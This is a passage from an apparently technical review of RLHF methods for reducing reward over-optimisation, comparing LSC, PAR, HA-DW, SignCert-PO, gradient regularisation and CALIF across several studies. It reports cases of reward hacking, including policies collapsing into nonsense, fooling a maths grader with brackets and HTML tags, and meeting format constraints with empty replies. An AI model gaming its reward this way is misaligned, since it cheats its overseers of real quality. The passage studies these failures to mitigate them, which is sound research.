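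Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much. At a success rate of 12.5%, a right answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.77 instead of the ideal 0.875. But this one-eighth reduction comes from including a response's own reward in the mean, and over all groups it shrinks the expected update by the same factor at every success rate. Wrong answers get −0.18 instead of −0.125, so their penalty is too large.

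The paper also states that the group mean is unbiased when we count all groups. Unmixed groups contribute nothing to the update, so a bias that appears only when we exclude them doesn't mean that training has lost any signal. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update within mixed groups at a 12.5% success rate is a third larger than the true gradient. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that training neglects hard prompts.

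A check on real prompts is similarly ambiguous. Yang and colleagues took 100 prompts that a model had answered correctly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 answers to each. The new success rate was below one in eight on 39 prompts, where the eight-sample baseline had therefore been too high, and one in eight or more on the other 61.

### The proposed correction

Their correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across batches. It multiplies each advantage by

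λ · exp(± |p̂ − C|),

where p̂ is the group's success rate and λ is a constant. When the group does worse than C, the sign is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. When the group does better than C, the signs are reversed.

With C = 0.5 and λ = 1, HA-DW raises the right answer's advantage from 0.875 to 1.27 in a group with one right answer in eight, and moves each wrong answer's from −0.125 to −0.086. The gap between right and wrong grows from 1 to 1.36, so the prompt gets about a third more weight. A group with seven right answers in eight gets the same increase. HA-DW therefore shifts weight towards very hard and very easy prompts and away from those near C.

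HA-DW raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks in all nine comparisons, which covered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three training methods (GRPO, GSPO and DAPO). The gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 points. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, or to 48.0 when both runs had the same budget of generated tokens.

These gains more likely come from a change in how much each prompt counts than from a more accurate baseline. In another comparison, doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses raised the average by only 0.5 points, against 2.2 for HA-DW with groups of eight, even though doubling removes about three-quarters of the baseline error at a 12.5% success rate. If that error were the main problem, the larger groups should have recovered much of HA-DW's gain.

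Yang and colleagues extend the theory to rewards between 0 and 1 when training skips any group whose scores all lie within some threshold of each other. A learned reward model almost never produces exact ties, so an ordinary run skips no groups and the effect disappears. It could return if a developer filtered out groups with a narrow spread. Without that filtering, a small group's mean is noisy but not systematically too high or too low, and the medians discussed earlier are a response to that noise.

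### Cost and stale references

A group baseline needs no extra responses, because the ones that set the baseline also train the policy, but a reference from the starting policy needs its own samples. Fu and colleagues trained on about 33,000 prompts, with one new response per prompt in each epoch. One reference response per prompt adds 33,000 responses, as many as one epoch of training generates, and ten per prompt add 330,000. Wang and colleagues had about 22,000 helpfulness prompts for the alignment stage, so 64 responses for each would come to 1.4 million.

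Generating a reference response takes less compute than training on one because it needs no gradient. Shen and colleagues generated theirs before training began, so the extra sampling didn't slow the reinforcement-learning loop. The compute required can still be substantial, as it was for InfAlign, which used 100 responses per prompt.

Samples drawn in advance describe the starting policy, so they become outdated as training raises the policy's scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and training raises all of them by two points. The old 85th percentile is now the 17th percentile of the policy's scores. If training only subtracts the reference from the reward, an outdated reference only adds noise. Shen and colleagues propose a second round of training that draws new baseline responses from the improved policy, but they didn't test it.

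Under LSC, by contrast, refreshing the reference changes the standard that training aims for. In this example, the curve's slope at an average response falls from 0.74 to 0.28 as the policy improves, which is the saturation the method is meant to produce. If the developer recalculated the 85th percentile from the new policy, the slope would return to 0.74, and training would again push for higher scores. Doing this repeatedly would keep the curve from ever levelling off.

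A developer who retrains the reward model has to update the references, because the new model may have different offsets. The new model can rescore the sampled responses if the developer kept them. Only a trained predictor would need to be fitted from scratch.

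## Does this reduce over-optimisation in practice?

In small experiments, centring the reward and applying a saturating curve delayed over-optimisation. It's less clear whether this also improves the best policy reached during training. Wang and colleagues found that LSC beat the raw reward at every distance from the starting policy, but in tests by Fu and colleagues, plain PPO, LSC and PAR all peaked at about the same level.

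### LSC with a single reward

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XXS, a very small member of Google's PaLM 2 family, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used human comparisons published by Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and about 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set was used to train a T5-base reward model with 220 million parameters, and the other half supplied prompts for PPO. Each PPO run lasted 20,000 steps. They tested each reward at eight KL penalty strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness.

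The win rates came from two evaluators that were not used in training. One was T5-XXL, the larger reward model, with the quantile-based definition of a win described earlier. The other was PaLM 2 M, which compared a response from the trained policy with one from the starting policy eight times in each order, and the majority choice counted. LSC had the higher win rate at every KL divergence, for both goals and with both evaluators. The paper plots the win rates without giving numbers, so the size of LSC's advantage is less clear than its direction.

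The PaLM 2 M result is stronger evidence than the T5-XXL result, because T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as T5-base and may share its mistakes. The T5-XXL evaluation for helpfulness also defined a win as beating the 85th percentile, which is the standard LSC trains for.

At about the same KL divergence, LSC produced fewer very low and very high reward-model scores. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in very high scores as reduced reward hacking, but this narrowing follows from the algebra even with a perfect reward model. On prompt A from the earlier example, at a KL divergence of 0.56, the optimal policy for the raw reward gives response 1 about 1.2% of the time and response 8 about 48% of the time. With LSC centred on the 85th percentile, these shares are 0.6% and 44%.

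Comparing the two reward models is more informative. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into 20 bands by T5-base score and looked at the T5-XXL scores in each band. If T5-base scores keep rising but T5-XXL scores don't, the policy is probably exploiting errors in T5-base. LSC reduced this mismatch, most clearly among the highest-scoring responses.

LSC also made two shortcuts much less common. Policies trained on the raw reward for helpfulness tended to format their answers as lists, while those trained for harmlessness often told the user to consult a professional. Wang and colleagues found the second pattern by looking for common topics in the responses of a raw-reward policy at a KL divergence of about 14. They then counted responses containing any of seven words, such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". But they searched for topics only in the raw-reward policy's responses, so they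 could have missed a different shortcut in the LSC policy, such as refusing more often.

These results are from 2024 and used models far smaller than today's leading systems. They support the claim that LSC gets more improvement from a given KL divergence, but they don't show how it would work with a much stronger policy and reward model.

### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues compared nine training methods using PPO on Gemma2-2B. The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, and the table shows length-controlled win rates. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

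| Method | How it changes the reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | No change | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | Penalises large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Meanstd | Standardises with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
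| Clip | Caps scores at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Minmax | Rescales by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | Log-sigmoid centred on the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | Average sigmoid over reference responses | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the epoch, plain PPO had collapsed. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy wrote phrases such as "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". LSC did much better, though its win rate against the starting policy was slightly below 50%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, LSC scored 4.8 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the starting policy, 5.1 for PAR and 1.9 for plain PPO.

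The best checkpoints were nearly equal. The nine results lie within about 3 points of each other, and a win rate of 70% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than its supposed best one.

PAR therefore extended the period in which a developer could safely stop training, but it didn't raise the peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reward hacking may be inevitable if training continues indefinitely. When they extended training to two epochs, PAR kept its high win rate, while Minmax and WARM did not.

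In this experiment, DeepSeek-V3 judged ten checkpoints during the epoch, and the best plain PPO checkpoint was as good as PAR. When reliable judgements are expensive or arrive late, a developer can't easily tell when quality starts to fall, and PAR's longer safe period leaves more room for error.

The strong result for Minmax suggests that much of PAR's advantage may come from the size of its rewards. Minmax has no per-prompt reference or curve. It just subtracts one number and divides by the range of scores seen so far. If that range is 10 points, the division has the same effect on the optimum as raising the KL coefficient from the 0.005 used in these experiments to 0.05. Fu and colleagues also tuned the settings so that the reward-model score would keep growing, which probably made plain PPO more likely to collapse. Plain PPO with a separately tuned KL penalty would be a fairer comparison.

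### When higher scores stopped helping

Fu and colleagues found that, with every method that reshaped the reward, the judged win rate fell once the predicted preference passed about 0.8. PAR avoided most of this decline by keeping the prediction low.

The raw score showed a similar limit. Plain PPO, Meanstd, Clip and LSC began to show reward hacking when the reward-model score reached about 6.0, while PAR and Minmax stayed below that score during the first epoch. This fits the nearly equal peaks. The methods seem to behave in much the same way as their scores rise, but PAR's score rises less in the time available.

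The reward model's accuracy may help explain the limit. On held-out pairs, it gave the higher score to the response people preferred about 70% of the time. If its probabilities were calibrated, it would give the response it scored higher an average win probability of about 70%. A prediction above 80% against the starting policy would then be more confident than the model's usual prediction on human comparisons. But such a prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because the trained policy's responses may be better than the starting policy's by more than the usual difference between two responses in the dataset.

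A developer could measure the limit for a particular reward model and use it as a warning during training, without having a judge evaluate every checkpoint.

### Does removing the critic prevent reward hacking?

Fu and colleagues found no reward hacking when they used GRPO with groups of five responses. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the reward-model score fell too, so this looks more like unstable training than over-optimisation. PAR did only slightly better than the raw reward. This may be because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores full-sized updates after the PAR curve has flattened.

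One suggested explanation for why GRPO avoided hacking is that it has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. Two later experiments show that hacking can occur without a critic. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate against reference answers fell from 37.8% before training to 26.9% after.

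The other case comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). A language model graded solutions to school maths problems, with access to the correct answers. Without a KL penalty, training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy fooled the grader by adding brackets and HTML tags. These experiments used Dr. GRPO, so they don't show whether dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, offers some protection.

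### Why did LSC do well in one study and poorly in the other?

The studies differ in many ways, but the strength of the KL penalty is the most likely explanation. The table compares the first study's LSC runs for helpfulness with the second study's main LSC run.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0000003 |
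| Training | 20,000 steps of 32 responses | One pass through about 33,000 prompts |
| Estimate of the 85th percentile | Model trained on 64 responses per prompt | Normal formula applied to each prompt's reference scores |
| Evaluator | T5-XXL and PaLM 2 M | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Main comparison | At equal KL divergence | After equal training |

Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient that was a quarter of the smallest one in the other study. They also used the same coefficient for every method, which restrains LSC much less than PAR because LSC offers larger gains in reward. If the starting policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response with an average score can gain at most 1.34 in reward under LSC, but only about 0.5 under PAR. With the raw reward, a larger coefficient gave them a higher win rate, which also suggests that their usual penalty was too weak.

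Faster or longer training is unlikely to explain why LSC did worse in the other study. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate about 17 times higher and trained on about 640,000 responses, so one might expect more over-optimisation in their runs, although learning rates aren't directly comparable across models and optimisers.

The scale of the reward model's scores could matter too. If the Gemma reward model exaggerated the differences between responses, the raw scores would have been too large relative to the KL penalty, and LSC would have flattened at the wrong rate. The papers don't report enough about the spread of scores on each prompt to test this.

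Errors in the reference are a less likely explanation, because on a prompt like A, even a large shift in the centre has only a modest effect at equal KL divergence.

The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference. After one epoch of LSC, the average response length on AlpacaEval grew from 899 to 1,556. LSC won 53.8% of comparisons before a correction for length and 47.6% after. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar correction, so their evaluators might have rewarded longer answers.

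The results also conflict less than they appear to. On Gemma2-2B, LSC's best checkpoint had the highest win rate of any method, although the lead was small enough to be due to chance. LSC did poorly only when training continued past that checkpoint with a weak KL penalty. Running it on Gemma2-2B with KL coefficients between 0.02 and 0.14 would test this explanation.

### Down-weighting updates that may have the wrong sign

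Other recent methods try to reduce the effect of reward-model errors without changing the reward curve. Ono and colleagues focus on errors that give bad responses a positive advantage or good responses a negative one.

Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily a small error in the reward model could reverse each sign. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as a weighted sum with weights w. With a group-mean baseline, the advantage of response j is

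A_j = w · (h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the average of h over the group. Changing w by a distance τ can change A_j by at most τ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero, beyond which its sign flips, is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

A small Δ_j means the advantage's sign could easily flip, either because the advantage is close to zero or because the response is very different from the rest of the group. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error it guards against.

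Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their distances from the group average are 2 and 10, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the new advantages are 0.6 and −1, so the update reinforces the ordinary response and suppresses the unusual one. LSC would treat them the same, because it uses only their scores.

The reversal can also strongly reinforce a response that scored below average. For example, an unusual response with an advantage of −0.1 and a distance of 10 would get a new advantage of 1.9. In one set of tests, Ono and colleagues set ε so that the method reversed the sign of the advantage for 40% of responses in each batch.

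The experiments still show large gains in some settings. A stronger model, instead of human judges, compared the responses with reference answers. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| Task and model | Starting policy | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
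| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On summaries, SignCert-PO finished with a higher judged reward than Dr. GRPO reached at its peak, which is evidence that it produced a better policy rather than only delaying over-optimisation. But Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same stronger model that judged the results, which a developer without such a judge couldn't do. SignCert-PO also still needed a KL penalty, and the judged reward collapsed with both methods when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001.

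### Looking for flatter rewards

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward. If a tiny change in formatting greatly raises the score without changing the meaning, the reward model is probably wrong. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore penalises large policy gradients, which steers training towards policies where small changes have little effect on the reward.

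Let J be the average reward, φ the policy's parameters and g = ∇J(φ) the policy gradient. The method calculates g, temporarily moves the parameters by a small amount εg, and calculates the gradient again on the same responses. The difference,

(∇J(φ + εg) − ∇J(φ)) / ε,

approximates half the gradient of ‖g‖². Subtracting a multiple of it from the usual update discourages sharp peaks. In one set of maths experiments, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the added cost was small.

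On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached a win rate of 59.2% with gradient regularisation and no KL penalty. A tuned KL penalty gave 52.8%, and training with neither gave 44.2%. With models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gain over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels for the reward model and judged the responses, so these results don't show whether people would agree with its judgements.

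In the maths experiment where accuracy fell to 1.9%, the KL penalty raised final accuracy to 55.5% and gradient regularisation raised it to 67.8%.

The theory covers continuous actions instead of text, and it assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. It also doesn't rule out errors where the reward is flat. For example, a reward model might give every padded answer the same high score, and gradient regularisation would then do little to discourage padding. LSC and PAR have a different weakness, because they flatten all high rewards, including accurate ones.

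### References for instruction following

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses per-prompt references to correct a reward computed by a program. The program checks whether a response meets constraints such as length or format, but not whether it answers the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The response met the constraint but scored 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the same request without the constraint.

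The CALIF method samples two reference responses from the starting policy, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. It then computes each response's average log-probability per token under the starting policy, given only the request. These two values normally form a lower and an upper limit.

A new response below the lower limit gets the program's usual reward. Between the limits, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. Above the upper limit, it gets no reward, because a policy can make its text very predictable by repeating phrases. Removing the reward is harsher than LSC or PAR, which only stop increasing it at high scores.

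The table shows averages over five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| | Constraints met (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Program's reward only | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

CALIF preserved response quality but lost more than half of the gain in meeting constraints. Sampling noise may account for some of this loss. If the trained policy responded exactly as the starting policy does to the request alone, about half of its responses would have a higher likelihood than the single upper reference and so receive no reward, even if they met every constraint. Averaging several references could make the limit less arbitrary.

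CALIF uses references to judge likelihood instead of reward-model scores, so its results don't show whether LSC or PAR would work better. The main comparisons for SignCert-PO and gradient regularisation don't include LSC or PAR. In principle, a developer could combine a centred curve with SignCert-PO or gradient regularisation, but the gains might overlap.

### Larger models and laboratory use

Published tests of LSC and PAR on large models are hard to find, as are reports of laboratories using them. Companies often don't publish the details of their reward functions, so some may use these methods without reporting it.

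*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training language models, used raw scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model in its final RLHF run, with a penalty for overly long responses. It acknowledges that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response, but the run didn't apply a saturating curve.

The length penalty applies only when the raw score is positive, which brings back the problem of arbitrary offsets. All eight responses to prompt B have positive scores, so the penalty would apply to any that were too long. If the reward model's offset lowered every score by 10 points, none would receive it.
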